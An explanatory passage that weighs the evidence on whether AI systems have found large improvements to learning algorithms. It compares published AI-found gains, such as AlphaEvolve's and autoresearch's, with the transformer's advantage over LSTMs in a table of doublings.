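The lack of news about a large discovery is stronger evidence against one if the news would probably have leaked. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a company's AI has already found a much better learning algorithm. If there is a 90% chance that the public would have heard by now, the lack of news lowers this estimate to about 2%. If there is only a 30% chance, it lowers the estimate to about 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these chances is closer to the truth, but companies do publicize some internal finds. OpenAI, for example, said that GPT-5.6 Sol had run an experiment that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Sol trained a helper that guesses upcoming tokens, which makes the finished product faster but doesn't change its learning algorithm.

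### Compared with the transformer

The published gains are tiny beside the transformer's. This table also gives them in doublings:

| Change | Found by | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM, at the scale of 2023 | people | 352 | 8.5 |
| Muon instead of AdamW, 1.2 billion parameters | people | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Autoresearch's 20 changes, small model | AI | 1.12 | 0.17 |
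| AlphaEvolve's faster routine | AI | 1.01 | 0.01 |

Some of these figures measure compute and others measure time or text, so small differences between them mean little. But matching the transformer would take more than 580 improvements the size of AlphaEvolve's, or about 50 the size of autoresearch's whole two-day result. If autoresearch's agent found less in each new run than in the one before, as the apple-picking model predicts, it would never match the transformer.

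Human researchers have not found an idea as important as the transformer since 2017 either. Sakana AI (2026), a company whose chief technology officer helped invent the transformer, says that researchers keep making progress by adjusting the most popular methods, so they have little incentive to look for others. The company thinks major breakthroughs probably remain, because animals learn continuously and from much less data than current AI. AI agents that learn from researchers' papers and try to beat the current record may also keep adjusting popular methods instead of looking for new ones.

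An important idea might look minor at first. Even the transformer had a much smaller advantage in small models. Someone would have to train models of several sizes with each AI-found change to see whether its advantage grows with model size. Li and colleagues report full results for RS-MR at only one size, so nobody knows yet whether its 0.57% lead over Muon would grow or disappear in a larger model.
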